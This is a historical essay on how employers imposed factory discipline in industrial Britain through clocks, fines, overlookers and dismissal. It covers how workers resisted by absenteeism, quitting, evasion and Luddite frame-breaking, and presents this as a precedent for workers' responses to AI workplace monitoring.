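# Resistance to Factory Discipline in the Industrial Revolution as a Precedent for Worker Resistance to AI Monitoring

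## How did the factory change the control of work?

Factory discipline is an employer's control of hours, pace and conduct at work through rules, supervision, fines and dismissal. British manufacturers made it the normal way to run a textile mill between about 1770 and 1850, and many of their workers resisted. They stayed away on Mondays, quit, cheated on their hours, broke machines, went on strike and petitioned Parliament for shorter hours. Employers today can also use AI monitoring, which is software that records what workers do and uses statistical or machine-learning models to score, rank, flag or direct them. To judge what the earlier resistance suggests about how workers will respond to AI monitoring, we first need to know what the factory changed, because workers compared factory discipline with the way they had worked before.

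### Work before the factory

Before mechanisation, much of Europe's industry used the putting-out system, in which merchants supplied materials to people who worked at home or in small workshops and paid them per piece. UC Davis' *Factory Discipline* (1999), a chapter from an economic history course, describes the usual week. On Saturday workers took their finished goods to the merchant's warehouse and collected their pay. They rested that evening and on Sunday, then gradually returned to work on Monday, Tuesday or even Wednesday. By Thursday the deadline was close, and a weaver with a whole warp to finish might work through Friday night. Nobody supervised them. Merchants charged a weekly fee for materials kept past the agreed date, partly to cover the capital tied up in unfinished cloth, but workers who planned a week off took no materials. Large businesses also used this system. In early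 eighteenth-century Lancashire, a couple of manufacturers each gave out work to more than 2,000 people across many villages.

Workers often took Monday off and worked harder late in the week, a custom they called Saint Monday. The historian E. P. Thompson, in *Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism* (1967), found it among shoemakers, tailors, colliers, printers, potters, weavers and cutlers, and workers in some places took Tuesday off too. According to tradition, the handloom went to a slow chant of "Plen-ty of Time" early in the week and to "A day t'lat", a day too late, on Thursday and Friday. Some small masters accepted the custom and used Monday to take in finished work and give out more.

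In the Staffordshire potteries of the 1830s and 1840s, skilled men set the rhythm of work and others had to follow it. The men worked at piece rates, hired their own child helpers, and spent much of Monday and Tuesday drinking the previous week's earnings. Women and children worked short hours on those days, doing preparation. From Wednesday to Saturday everyone worked fourteen and sometimes sixteen hours a day. An old potter looking back in 1903 deplored the custom, but doubted that the women and boys could have survived the last four days without the lighter start to the week.

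Thompson used such cases to distinguish two ways of measuring work. In task-oriented work, people organise their effort around finishing a job, at hours and a pace they choose. In timed labour, an employer buys work by the hour and so has an interest in every minute. Thompson thought task-oriented work was easier for workers to make sense of, because they can see why it is needed (the cow has to be milked, the grain has to come in before the storm). It also mixes work with the rest of life, which looks wasteful to anyone used to working by the clock. A weaver with a smallholding recorded in his diary of 1782 and 1783 that he wove eight and a half or nine yards on a rainy day, but only two and three-quarters on the day his cow calved. The next day he walked to Halifax to buy her medicine.

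Thompson placed the shift from task work to timed labour at the moment of hiring, when a worker's time starts to cost somebody else money, rather than at the arrival of the factory: "Time is now currency: it is not passed but spent." Farmers in the mid-seventeenth century already measured their fields in "dayworks", the area a good mower could cut in a day, and hired ploughmen knew timed labour long before spinners did. The factory extended it to weavers, potters and metalworkers who were used to selling finished pieces.

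Putting workers and machines under one roof did not by itself change who controlled the work. By the 1840s probably more than 30,000 framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-powered machines, worked in shops where they rented a machine and floor space. The owner of a machine worth 120 shillings charged one shilling a week, a gross return of about 43 per cent a year, and earned the same from a slow knitter as from a fast one. He therefore had little reason to care when knitters turned up, and many shops stayed open for fourteen to seventeen hours so that they could come and go.

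Workers who set their own hours often earned different amounts from week to week. The UC Davis chapter tabulates the weekly output of 120 home workers over sixteen weeks in 1845. An individual's output typically varied by 53.7 per cent of the average, and the whole group's by only 6.8 per cent. In a workshop of 54, the figures were 37.8 and 8.0 per cent. If slack trade had caused the bad weeks, everyone would have had them at the same time, and the group's total would have varied about as much as each person's. The figures don't show whether workers missed days because of drinking, illness or harvest work. Plenty of independent workers earned much the same every week, but they too chose their own hours.

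### The instruments of factory discipline

The economic historian Sidney Pollard, in *Factory Discipline in the Industrial Revolution* (1963), sorted employers' methods into the stick (punishment), the carrot (reward) and the attempt to give workers a new morality. Most of the methods in daily use were punishments.

Clocks and bells regulated work well before the cotton mill. Around 1700 the ironmaster Crowley governed his works with a law book of more than 100,000 words. A Monitor kept a time-sheet for each day-worker, to the minute, with entries for "Come" and "Run". A Warden rang the bell at five in the morning for work, at eight for breakfast, at noon for dinner and at eight in the evening to close. Crowley deducted one and a half of those fifteen hours for meals and expected no smoking, singing, quarrelling or reading the news during the other thirteen and a half. After discovering that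 some clerks favoured the men by using a slow clock in the morning and a fast one at night, he ruled that only the Monitor's clock counted and had the Warden keep his watch locked up.

Workers in some early mills distrusted the factory clock. Thompson quotes a worker at Braid's mill who said that only the master and his son had watches there, apart from one workman whose watch the master took because he had told the others the time. A Dundee witness said that managers often put the factory clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and dismissed people who knew too much about it. A third witness described a minute hand that dropped three minutes at once, which cut a half-hour dinner break to twenty-seven minutes. He was speaking to Sadler's Committee, a parliamentary inquiry of 1831–32 whose chairman was campaigning for a ten-hour day, and testimony of this kind cannot establish how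 common the trick was. Thompson attributed the practice to "some of the worst masters".

Printed rules replaced the master's spoken orders. Josiah Wedgwood had a code for his pottery by 1780, and the Soho Foundry, which built James Watt's steam engines, had one in 1796. The rules applied to supervisors as well as workers. An observer of John Marshall's flax mills in 1821 reported that an overseer lost his job at once if he was found talking to a worker, or even "a yard out of his ground". Other rules had little to do with output, such as the ban on shouting, whistling, loud talk and foul names at Thomas Fernley's cotton mill in Stockport. Some employers also regulated behaviour outside work. The cotton firm Horrocks paid a man for years to see that its child workers did not loiter in the streets on Sundays. Pollard interprets this moral campaign as practical, since a worker who did not care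 about respectability would not respond to the other incentives either.

At Samuel Oldknow's mill and at Braid's, the master locked the gates against workers who came a minute or two late. Wedgwood, who had no steam engine to set the pace for his potters, was gentler. His clerk was to praise the punctual and give latecomers repeated warnings. After that the clerk docked the pay of workers on wages and sent piece workers away until breakfast-time. As late as the 1890s, 21 of 32 linen mills in Belfast locked out piece workers who were a few minutes late, although these workers already lost pay for the time they missed. Economists still argue about what those employers gained.

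Employers punished most ordinary offences with fines. These ran from sixpence to two shillings, or roughly two hours' to a day's wages, and were meant to hurt. Offences recorded at one early cotton mill between 1805 and 1813 include "Dancing in Room", "Riding on each other's back" and "Terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face". Employers who kept the money had a further reason to fine workers freely, and miners complained bitterly about deductions for sending up small coal or stones. At Galloway's engineering works, by contrast, the men themselves collected the fines for obscene language.

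Overlookers watched the workers, and Marshall put two or more in each room. In many mills, the people directly in charge of children had no training in the job and earned piece rates, so they earned more when they drove the children harder. Several prominent owners, including Marshall, prohibited beating. A cotton master named John Bolling said he could not stop his spinners from doing it.

Pollard judged dismissal to be the main deterrent, and its effect depended on the labour market. It worked well for Marshall and his partner Benyon at Shrewsbury, where no other mill competed for workers, but badly where skilled workers were scarce. When Watt lost his temper with an engineer and demanded his dismissal, Watt's partner Matthew Boulton quietly moved the man elsewhere until Watt's anger had passed. Blacklists extended the punishment to other firms, and Pollard thought historians had underrated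 them.

Factories kept piece rates from the putting-out system, but the weaver at home had chosen his own hours, while the mill hand on piece rates was also subject to the bell, the gate and the overlooker. In 1833, of 67,819 workers in 225 cotton mills, 47.1 per cent were on piece rates and 43.7 per cent on day wages (the basis of pay for the rest is unknown). Pollard also saw the spread of piece rates as a sign that employers' beliefs had changed. Earlier employers had assumed that workers wanted a fixed income and would stop once they had it, whereas the new managers expected more effort in return for more money. Some of them then cut the rate when output rose, as at Soho and Wedgwood's works.

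The evidence that factories relied more on punishment than on reward is clearest for children, who together with adolescents made up 40 to 45 per cent of cotton workers. In 1833 the Factory Commission, a government inquiry into mill labour, sent owners a questionnaire that asked what they did "to enforce obedience on the part of the children". Pollard sorted the replies from 595 mills in four districts.

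| Method | Kind | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Negative | 353 |
| Threat of dismissal | Negative | 48 |
| Fines and deductions | Negative | 101 |
| Corporal punishment | Negative | 55 |
| Complaint to parents | Negative | 13 |
| Degrading dress or badge | Negative | 3 |
| Confinement to the mill | Negative | 2 |
| **All negative** | | **575** |
| Reward or premium | Positive | 23 |
| Promotion or higher wages | Positive | 9 |
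| Kindness | Positive | 2 |
| **All positive** | | **34** |

Employers were describing their own practices, and most mainly wanted to deny that they beat children, so 55 is certainly too low for corporal punishment. Pollard left out answers he thought empty, such as "scolding", "persuasion" and "kind words". Including them would move a few mills into the positive column but would hardly close a gap of seventeen to one. The table doesn't cover adults, for whom payment by results was a common incentive.

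### Early attempts to score conduct

A few employers tried something closer to a rating. Robert Owen, the reforming manager of the New Lanark cotton mills in Scotland, hung a four-sided piece of wood over each machine and called it a "silent monitor". Its sides were black, blue, yellow and white, from worst to best. Each day Owen marked every superintendent on the previous day's work, and each superintendent marked his own workers. The colour facing outward showed the whole room that person's mark. Owen entered the marks in a book, which he inspected periodically.

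John Wood, a Bradford spinner, made a child who had done wrong hold up a card with the offence written on it. For something worse, the child walked up and down with the card, then had to tell everyone in the room, and at the highest stage confessed to workers in other rooms. Marshall fixed a card to each machine showing its output. At Belper in Derbyshire, the Strutt family built a round mill where an overseer at the centre could see into all eight segments. The Derbyshire Historic Environment Record dates it to 1813 and repeats a claim that it was modelled on Samuel and Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a plan for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate without the inmates knowing when he was looking.

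These devices are the closest precedents for AI scoring, but Pollard considered the subtler punishments, including Wood's cards, "so rare as to be curious rather than significant". Shame of that kind works only if the other workers accept the rule that the child has broken. Pollard took Owen's monitor more seriously, because Owen made regular high profits and, in Pollard's view, did so largely by winning his workers' co-operation. But Owen also refused to allow beating and ran a well-placed business, so nobody can now isolate the monitor's effect. Other masters suspected that his success had other causes. They also tended to believe that a workman was poor because he lacked industry and thrift, so appealing to his pride seemed pointless to them.

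### How long people worked

Most of the increase in working hours seems to have come before 1800. Hans-Joachim Voth's *The Longest Years* (2001) gives the best-known estimates, which are that the average man in England worked 2,576 hours in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. Because there were no suitable records of working hours, Voth used criminal trials, where witnesses stated under oath what they were doing at a given time. If 45 per cent of witnesses were at paid work during the sixteen waking hours, for example, the average working day would be seven hours and twelve minutes. Voth corrected for the clustering of crimes at certain hours and applied the same reasoning to the year.

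Voth estimates that annual working hours rose by 780 between 1760 and 1830, or 30 per cent of the 1760 figure. (His text gives 23 per cent, which is the increase as a share of the 1830 figure.) His 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 138 to 1,422 hours, so the data indicate an increase but leave its size very uncertain. The 1830 sample has only 166 witnesses from London and 28 from the North. In his earlier work on London, he found that the working day hardly changed, at around eleven hours. The extra time came from Mondays and from religious and political holidays.

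This evidence does not show that the factory caused the increase. London had few mills, and when Voth divided his witnesses by sector, annual hours rose in farming and in trade and services. In manufacturing they fell from 3,614 in the middle of the eighteenth century to 3,028 in 1800, then rose to 3,430 in 1830. The mid-century manufacturing figure is based on 56 people, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

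Sheng's later paper, *Did women have an industrious revolution*, raises two more serious objections. It applied the same method to women in the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and found that their working hours rose only 3 per cent between the 1750s and about 1830, or 10 per cent after removing observations closely tied to a crime. The women in the sample did not observe Saint Monday even in the 1750s. Sheng also argued that court records over-represent certain activities, since a shopkeeper at her counter is more likely to witness a theft than a silk-winder in a garret. Removing the crime-related observations lowered the estimate for the 1750s from 3,070 hours to 2,298. A difference that large means the absolute levels in this kind of study deserve little trust. The direction of change in men's hours is more reliable than its size.

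The economic historian Gregory Clark (2001), in *The Industrious Revolution*, doubted that there was any long-run rise in how much farm labourers worked. Four regular workers on a Bedfordshire estate put in an average of 291.5 days in 1647–48, close to the 300 days typical of 1850, and threshers threshed no more grain a day in the nineteenth century than in the thirteenth. Textile workers were the exception, and Clark estimated that the factory raised their effective hours by as much as 30 per cent. This fits the other evidence that the people with most to lose from factory discipline were those, mostly men in the hand trades, who had previously decided for themselves when to work.

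### Was clock time new?

Paul Glennie and Nigel Thrift argued that people used clock time well before the factory, disputing the impression some readers have taken from Thompson's essay that factories taught working people to live by the clock. They made the case first in *Reworking E.P. Thompson's 'Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism'* (1996) and then at greater length in their book *Shaping the Day* (2009). They searched churchwardens' accounts from about 1400 to 1700 and found that the number of church clocks rose notably in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, with larger dials and more frequent chimes. In Bristol the public had ready access to clock time by the late Middle Ages. Post rooms logged the arrival of letters in the later sixteenth century, witnesses gave courts the hour of an event, and private clocks spread quickly between the 1670s and the 1720s. All of this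 happened before the first cotton mills. Kevin Birth's *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time* (2022) argues that Thompson also misunderstood how pre-industrial societies reasoned about time and so gave an incomplete picture of the transition.

Much of the objection holds. Thompson had already conceded part of it, since he thought most English parishes must have had a church clock by 1600. A church clock does not prove that parishioners ran their day by it, and sundials stayed in use into the nineteenth century, but the idea that workers did not understand hours and minutes is no longer tenable. Thompson's own evidence counts against it. Crowley's clerks could not have exploited the difference between fast and slow clocks in 1700 unless they and the men understood clock time, and masters would have had no reason to confiscate watches from workers who could not use them.

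The part of Thompson's account about power still holds. The mill owner decided which clock was right, put a price on each minute and punished people who kept a rival clock. Workers who had been familiar with clock time all their lives could still object to that control. People who use AI every day may likewise object when it supervises them, which is a reason not to attribute resistance to unfamiliarity.

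### Five forms of resistance

Workers had five main ways of fighting back. Exit is refusing or quitting a job. Evasion is staying in the job while dodging, gaming or deceiving the controls, as Crowley's men did with the help of his clerks. Machine-breaking is the destruction of equipment, for which the Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s, are still known. Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and workers acting together, backed by the threat of a strike. Legislation, the slowest of the five, means getting the state to limit what an employer may demand, which was the aim of the campaign for a ten-hour day. These methods differ in how many people they need. One spinner could quit or cheat on the time alone, but a strike needed most of a workroom, and a law needed the votes of men in Parliament who had never worked in a mill.

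## How did the first factory workers resist?

Workers could quit without organising, and in Manchester around 1818 they did so often. The cotton-spinning firm McConnel and Kennedy regularly replaced spinners who had not arrived within two or three hours of starting time on a Monday, because it assumed they had left for good. Pollard puts the firm's turnover at 20 workers a week, or about 100 per cent a year. This is consistent with *Industrial Relations and the Industrial Revolution* (Huberman, 1991), which uses the firm's records to put its workforce at about 1,020 in 1816. Turnover was 20 per cent a year at John Marshall's flax mill in a suburb of Leeds and 16 per cent at the Strutts' cotton mills in the Derbyshire countryside.

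The most likely reason for the gap is the number of other jobs within walking distance. In 1838 the parish of Manchester had 182 working cotton mills with 39,000 workers, and the UC Davis chapter estimates that a cotton worker there could walk to at least 100 possible employers. Someone who left the Strutts probably had to leave the district and perhaps give up a house, since rural mill owners were often also landlords. The Strutts also made leaving expensive by holding back a sixth of wages for three months, starting in the early 1800s, and paying it out as "quarterly gift money" after deductions for misconduct. Marshall gave each worker in his best department a bonus of a week's wage every quarter. Pollard's figures can't separate the effects of location, housing and deferred pay.

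Some of the turnover had nothing to do with resistance, because firms dismissed people and boys outgrew their jobs. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, estimated from the ages of Manchester cotton workers in 1818 that between 36 and 58 per cent of boys working at thirteen had left the industry by eighteen, because the mills had too few adult jobs for them. An annual turnover rate of 100 per cent also doesn't mean that every worker left, since a restless minority may have passed through the same jobs several times. Still, turnover worried employers. The mill owner Samuel Greg junior complained above all of his workers' "restless and migratory spirit", and Pollard concluded that manufacturers preferred a worker who stayed to a better one who left.

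Other people refused to work in factories. Many early factories resembled workhouses and prisons, some by design, and working people knew it. One hosier, a manufacturer of stockings, tried to bring his knitters into his own workshop and found "the utmost distaste" for regular hours. The men wanted to come and go and take holidays as they pleased. Knitters who had kept their freedom also made ill-natured remarks to them after work. This disgusted the men so much that the hosier closed the workshop.

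His men could win because they had somewhere else to do the same work with the same tools. Owners of knitting workshops in the 1840s likewise said they wanted tighter control but felt they had to offer freedom to attract any workers. According to the UC Davis chapter, factories for hand-powered weaving and knitting failed in several trades before powered machines arrived. Powered mills generally had to pay more than home work did, which suggests dislike of factory discipline was widespread.

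### The handloom weavers

Handloom weavers, who wove cotton at home or in small workshops, were the largest group to stay out of the mills, and historians disagree about why. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, by the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), gives figures for the cotton industry, with earnings in old pence (twelve to the shilling).

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
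| Their weekly earnings | 240d | 99d |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly earnings | 121d | 124d |

The weavers' real earnings fell by more than half. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers were petitioning for help at the time and had a reason to exaggerate, but unsympathetic observers reported much the same decline. By 1820 a factory worker earned a quarter more than a weaver, and the number of weavers was still rising.

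David Landes, an economic historian, thought handloom weavers stayed out of the factories because they were stubborn, "unwilling to trade their independence for the better-paid discipline of the sheds". Duncan Bythell, who wrote a history of the weavers, thought that most of them had no other work to go to until factory work in the cotton districts expanded in the 1820s.

The figures up to 1820 support Bythell. Mills employed about 11,000 people in weaving that year, or one for every 22 handloom weavers. Cotton factories added 36,000 jobs of all kinds between 1806 and 1820, so even if handloom weavers had taken every one, four-fifths of the weavers of 1806 would still have been at their looms. Mills also rarely hired grown men from outside. Galbi found that half the workers in a sample of Manchester and Stockport mills in 1818–19 had started before they were ten, and only 7.8 per cent at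 twenty-one or later. When the Poor Law Commissioners, who ran poor relief, helped families move from the south of England to the northern mill towns in the 1830s, the mills hired the children but few if any of the parents. The fathers typically got labouring work at 10 shillings.

Landes's reading holds only if some weavers were offered mill work and turned it down. Until 1815 handloom weavers still earned more than factory workers, so a weaver who refused mill work would have been refusing a pay cut, and his refusal would be little evidence that he valued independence. Between 1815 and the early 1820s, few weavers could have been offered mill work. It is difficult to judge how workers feel about AI monitoring from how many of them quit for the same reason, because people without an alternative stay whether they mind or not.

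Landes has a better case for the years after that. Britain had 14,150 power looms in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833, yet it still had an estimated 250,000 handloom weavers in 1834, slightly more than in 1820. Some of them probably preferred poverty at home to the mill. But by the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, so the new sheds needed few workers for the cloth they made, and those workers could be boys. Home weaving was also easy to learn and cheap to start, so it kept drawing in people with no long tradition of independence to defend.

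Weavers had kept clear of the overlooker, but their independence was shrinking. In the good years between 1780 and 1800, they supposedly worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings. By the 1830s, according to the general view of the time, they had lost their free Mondays and worked fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week, for far less.

### Dodging the rules

Those who did enter the mills often bent the rules, most simply by not turning up. Some cotton spinners stayed away without notice and sent for their wages at the end of the week. A hostile observer described spinners who, as late as 1800, missed Monday and Tuesday and then worked night and day to clear their tavern debts. By one estimate, workers in South Wales in the 1840s still lost one week in five, and they worked only two-thirds of the time in the fortnight after the monthly pay day.

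Josiah Wedgwood could not stop his potters from attending the local wakes, which were annual parish festivals. In 1772 he wrote to his partner, Thomas Bentley, that the men would go even if they were sure to go to the Devil the next day. He had threatened them, and would have thrashed them if he could. In 1776 they took four days off for the wakes at Burslem. Wedgwood had tried harshness and kindness and promised them a long Christmas holiday, but he knew it was no use, "for Wakes must be observed though the World was to end with them".

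Wedgwood's potters did not need a union to stop work together, because custom fixed the date and everyone left at once. Wedgwood could not single out an offender, and he could hardly dismiss the whole works. He had more success against lateness, where each man acted alone. Thompson, drawing on later research, credits him with the first recorded system of clocking in. Even so, he had to set a fine of two shillings for workmen who forced their way through the gate lodge after the permitted time, and the potters returned to many of their old ways once he was no longer there in person.

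Some workers defended their idleness on principle. The ironmaster Crowley complained in his law book of men who "pretended a sort of right to loyter" because they could do enough work in less time than others. They thought they were selling an amount of work, not the thirteen and a half hours a day that Crowley thought he was buying.

It was hard for one worker to dispute the factory clock, since carrying a watch or telling others the time could cost him his job. Anonymous posters were safer. A strike placard from Todmorden, printed in about the 1830s, called the mill's engine operator a "piece of dirty suet" and hinted that somebody had been giving him ale to run the engine ten minutes over. Thompson thought that workers at this stage had stopped resisting timed work itself and begun to fight over their hours, which led to the campaign for a shorter working day.

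The Strutts' forfeits book, which Google Arts & Culture describes, is a more direct record of small offences. Each entry gives the date, the worker, the person who reported them, the offence and the deduction. Leaving work without permission was the most common offence. In 1807, when soldiers were in the neighbourhood, William Warren forfeited a week's wages for calling to some of them through the window. Ann Vallans and Fanny Farnsworth went off with soldiers without leave and lost thirteen weeks' wages. Thirteen weeks is a quarter, so they may have lost only the gift money withheld over that period, a little over two weeks' pay.

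The UC Davis chapter's list of fines from 1805 to 1813 also has an entry for calling to soldiers, so it probably comes from the same mills. Other workers on the list lost money for "Idleness & looking thro' window", sewing in mill time, sending out for ale and leaving their room to abuse the workers in another. A fine book like this is a poor measure of how much evasion went on, because it includes plain mistakes, such as badly tied knots and a broken thermometer, and omits whatever an overlooker missed or chose to ignore. But it does show that people kept talking, wandering off and amusing themselves in mills where they knew they could be fined for it.

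Employers also accused workers of stealing materials that the workers often saw as part of their pay. John Rule's *The labouring classes in early industrial England, 1750-1850* describes a long contest in the naval dockyards over "chips", the waste timber that shipwrights took home. The Admiralty tried in 1650 to replace the custom with a wage increase. In 1741 it allowed only chips made with an axe or adze, and in 1753 only as much as a man could carry untied under one arm. The shipwrights responded by cutting up good timber in working hours. Late wages gave them more reason to defend the custom, and in 1762 the Admiralty was fifteen months behind. By 1792 they were reportedly finishing early to prepare lengths that they could sell outside for a shilling each. The Admiralty replaced chips with an allowance in 1805. The dockyards were not factories, but private employers had similar trouble,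 and an ironworks at Merthyr fined workers five shillings for stealing coal.

Workers could also hold back effort. London hatters in the early nineteenth century regarded eight hats as a fair day's output. Engineers jeered at and intimidated any "very active fellow" who got ahead of the rest, a practice they called "chasing". They defended it by saying that overwork damaged their health. They also had a financial reason, because one fast worker could take an unfair share of the jobs and give the employer an excuse to cut everyone's piece rate.

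Huberman found the same behaviour among the spinners at McConnel and Kennedy. They controlled how the work was organised and would not produce more unless their wages rose with output. The firm accepted stable piece rates, which a Manchester list of prices formalised in 1829. Weekly output per worker, adjusted for the fineness of the yarn, rose by only 3 per cent between 1816 and 1825, but by 1838 it was 20 per cent above the 1825 level. The timing fits Huberman's argument that workers gave more effort once they trusted the rate, although the firm's move to longer spinning machines may explain part of the rise. Cotton spinners also fought openly, in a wave of strikes in 1818 and a dispute in 1829, but strike counts don't measure the effort they held back between disputes.

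### How employers answered

Some employers looked for new workers who would put up with discipline. The manufacturers Roebuck and Garbett left Birmingham for Prestonpans in Scotland partly because they preferred the "obedient turn of the Scots" to the independence of the local workers. When Henry Houldsworth brought machine spinning to Glasgow, he thought hand spinners so irregular in their work habits that he wanted to replace them as soon as possible.

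Children were the most important new workers, because they had never known any other way of working. In a survey of 143 water-powered mills in 1788, children made up two-thirds of those working on powered equipment. The Factory Commission of 1833 asked managers to compare workers employed "from infancy" with those who had started later. Galbi analysed 194 replies from cotton mills and found that 84 per cent of the managers who expressed a view preferred the early starters. One said that children who were not sent to work early acquired "idle habits which they seldom get rid of".

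These managers had a motive to defend child labour, which Parliament was about to restrict. Galbi thought that many were being frank, because 17 per cent either gave no answer or said that they couldn't compare the two groups. Wages are better evidence, since managers had no reason to pay for a quality they did not value. Among children of families that had moved north, two years of mill experience raised contract wages by 18 per cent for boys aged eleven to fifteen and by 26 per cent for girls, after allowing for age. That increase reflects skill as well as obedience, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Some mills would also have hired young children simply because they were cheap.

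Children resisted too. A manager admitted that the children "were very much beat at first" when the Catrine mills opened in Scotland. John Bolling, the cotton master who could not stop his spinners from hitting children, told the commission about three who had run away. One boy's mother brought him back and asked the firm to beat him. Bolling refused, and when he at last agreed to take the boy back, she beat her son herself.

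Mills relied less on children as the first generation of child workers grew up. The share of cotton workers under eighteen in Stockport fell from 58 per cent in the late 1810s to 36 per cent in 1835, before the law on child labour had fully taken effect. Galbi argues that managers could now hire adults who had been trained in a mill since childhood. In 1838, towns with a large cotton industry, and therefore many such adults, employed fewer children relative to men. If he is right, much of the early resistance disappeared because workers who remembered the old working week were succeeded by workers who did not, rather than because employers changed the older workers' minds.

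Employers tried to prevent workers from leaving by binding them to long contracts. Arkwright, who owned the first great cotton mills, bound his workers for three months, the Soho engineering works for three to five years, and some cotton mills for as long as twenty-one years. Pollard found that these contracts seldom produced hard work and that employers soon gave them up as a means of discipline. The contracts also bound the employers, who could no longer threaten workers with dismissal, and many masters abolished apprenticeship for this reason.

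Under the Master and Servant Acts, the British laws on employment contracts, employers could prosecute workers who broke them. In *Bondage*, the historian Alessandro Stanziani writes that these prosecutions followed the state of the economy, unlike vagrancy prosecutions, which public authorities started. We would expect this pattern if employers turned to the courts mainly when they were short of workers, though Stanziani makes the point only in passing.

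Employers could use blacklists against workers who had already left. Pollard thought these lists an important support of the "reign of terror" that passed for discipline in many works, although workers seldom mentioned them even in their complaints. His sources include letters that other firms sent to the Dowlais ironworks in 1803, 1820 and 1828. In the north-eastern coalfield, a one-year contract and a character note from the last employer could together tie miners down almost like serfs. Families who moved north in the 1830s also needed a certificate from a named person, who vouched that the worker was "honest, industrious, sober, and peaceable" and said he would hire the worker himself. A bad reputation could therefore lose a worker the next job as well as the present one, which made both quitting and cheating riskier.

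Factory villages extended the employer's power to the worker's whole life, because he controlled the housing, schooling and streets. Workers under twenty at the Strutts' and Arkwright's mills had to attend school for four hours on Saturday afternoons and on Sundays. Some of these employers also tried to take over the holidays that they could not abolish. Arkwright's mill at Cromford held a feast in 1776 for 500 workers and their children, and Cromford and Belper held annual balls as late as 1781. The master chose when to hold such feasts, and they reflected well on him, whereas the wakes had been parish festivals.

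### Weaknesses in the evidence

Employers wrote most of these records. Pollard suggests that when they called a worker "idle" or "dissolute", they meant that he did not respond to their punishments and rewards. A worker who took Monday off and finished his pieces by Saturday could be called idle in this sense.

The surviving papers also come mainly from big firms. Much of what historians know about Wedgwood's potters comes from his company's archive of 60,000 manuscripts. In *Josiah Wedgwood and Factory Discipline*, McKendrick suggested that the archive's awkward arrangement may have put off earlier historians. McConnel and Kennedy had more than 1,000 workers when the median Manchester textile firm had fewer than 400. Huberman considers the firm's high turnover typical of the period, but small mills left few records to check this against.

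Parliamentary inquiries recorded workers' own words, usually from people who wanted Parliament to act. In 1845, framework knitters gave one inquiry the strong impression that their wages had halved in thirty years. According to British History Online's *The City of Leicester*, wages had probably stayed about the same over that period, although the knitters' standard of living had fallen. Their account of how they lived may be more reliable than their figures. Hardly anyone took statements from workers who quit, so the most common form of resistance at some mills is recorded only as the percentage who left.

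The motives behind secret resistance can be uncertain. Dodd, in *Letter XXVII Belper*, asked why the Strutts had fortified their mills. One party told him that workers had quarrelled with the firm over wages and other matters, and that large piles of cotton were burned after the Strutts ignored several threatening letters. In another version, the trouble began with the town's butchers, who resented the Strutts for making their workers buy the firm's meat.

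## Were the Luddites fighting factory discipline?

Most Luddites were not fighting factory discipline, because they did not work in factories. They were textile workers and their neighbours in three districts of England, and they broke machines mainly between March 1811 and the spring of 1812. We can judge their motives better than those of whoever burned the Strutts' cotton, because many of them explained themselves in writing. Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* collects the letters, songs and proclamations that they and their sympathisers wrote between 1811 and 1816. Many signed themselves Ned Ludd. According to the story, Ned was an apprentice knitter who was ordered to "square his needles", meaning adjust his stocking frame, and flattened the works with a hammer.

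All three districts were short of work and food. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) traces the slump to Britain's blockade of ports under French control, which led the United States to close its own ports to British ships in 1809. Poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 then pushed up the price of bread. Binfield (2004), in *Luddites and Luddism*, thinks these troubles threatened textile workers more than machines did, and that machines were the easiest target.

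### Framework knitters in the Midlands

The first Luddites were framework knitters in the villages around Nottingham, and the movement soon spread to Derbyshire and Leicestershire. Most of them rented their frames and owed the rent whether or not they had work. They made stockings and lace for hosiers, who paid by the piece and had little control over how fast the knitters worked.

The knitters' complaints were about money and the state of the trade. Piece rates were falling. Speculators had bought frames for the rental income, which brought more people into the trade, and knitters accused these newcomers of being among the first to cut wages. Hosiers also gave work to "colts", who had not served the legally required seven-year apprenticeship. The most hated product was the "cut-up", a stocking cut from flat cloth and sewn up the back. Knitters made a proper "full-fashioned" stocking in one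 piece without a seam. Cut-ups came from wide frames, which needed less skill and which knitters had long used for pantaloons without dispute. The *Nottingham Review* reported in December 1811 that men were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods were worthless and deceptive.

The early attacks were restrained. At Arnold, early in 1811, knitters disabled frames that were making cut-ups by removing the jack-wires, which did no lasting damage. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd at Arnold smashed fifty frames. That November, attackers broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell and destroyed the wide frames but left the standard ones, although they also broke all his furniture in revenge for the gunfire that had killed one of them. In February 1812 the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, told the Commons that rioters had broken nearly 1,000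 frames, according to Hansard.

The Luddites made the same demands in their letters. In March 1812 one writer told George Rowbottom, a hosier, that nobody in four nearby places would take out work unless it was "full price full fashion and proper price and size". He added a drawing of a gallows. A longer declaration, dated 1 January 1812 from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest", appears in Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*. In it, the Luddites promised to break frames that made "spurious articles", frames that did not pay the rents and prices agreed in 1809 and 1810, and any frame whose workman did not receive his wages in coin. They claimed a legal right to do this under a charter Charles II granted their trade in 1663, and declared the 1788 Act against frame-breaking null and void.

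One grievance does resemble a dispute over monitoring. Mr J. Smith, a member of Parliament for Nottingham, told the Commons that masters often oppressed workmen in the way they measured the work. The January declaration likewise threatened lace frames that were "not working by the rack", a standard count of meshes. Knitters wanted an agreed measure because their pay depended on it, as someone on piece rates today might want an agreed way of counting tasks. But the hosiers measured only finished goods. They did not know how long a knitter had sat at the frame, so the knitters had no reason to complain about being timed.

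In late November 1811 the Luddites were also breaking some frames because women worked them, so their defence of a skilled trade was partly an attempt to keep other people out of it.

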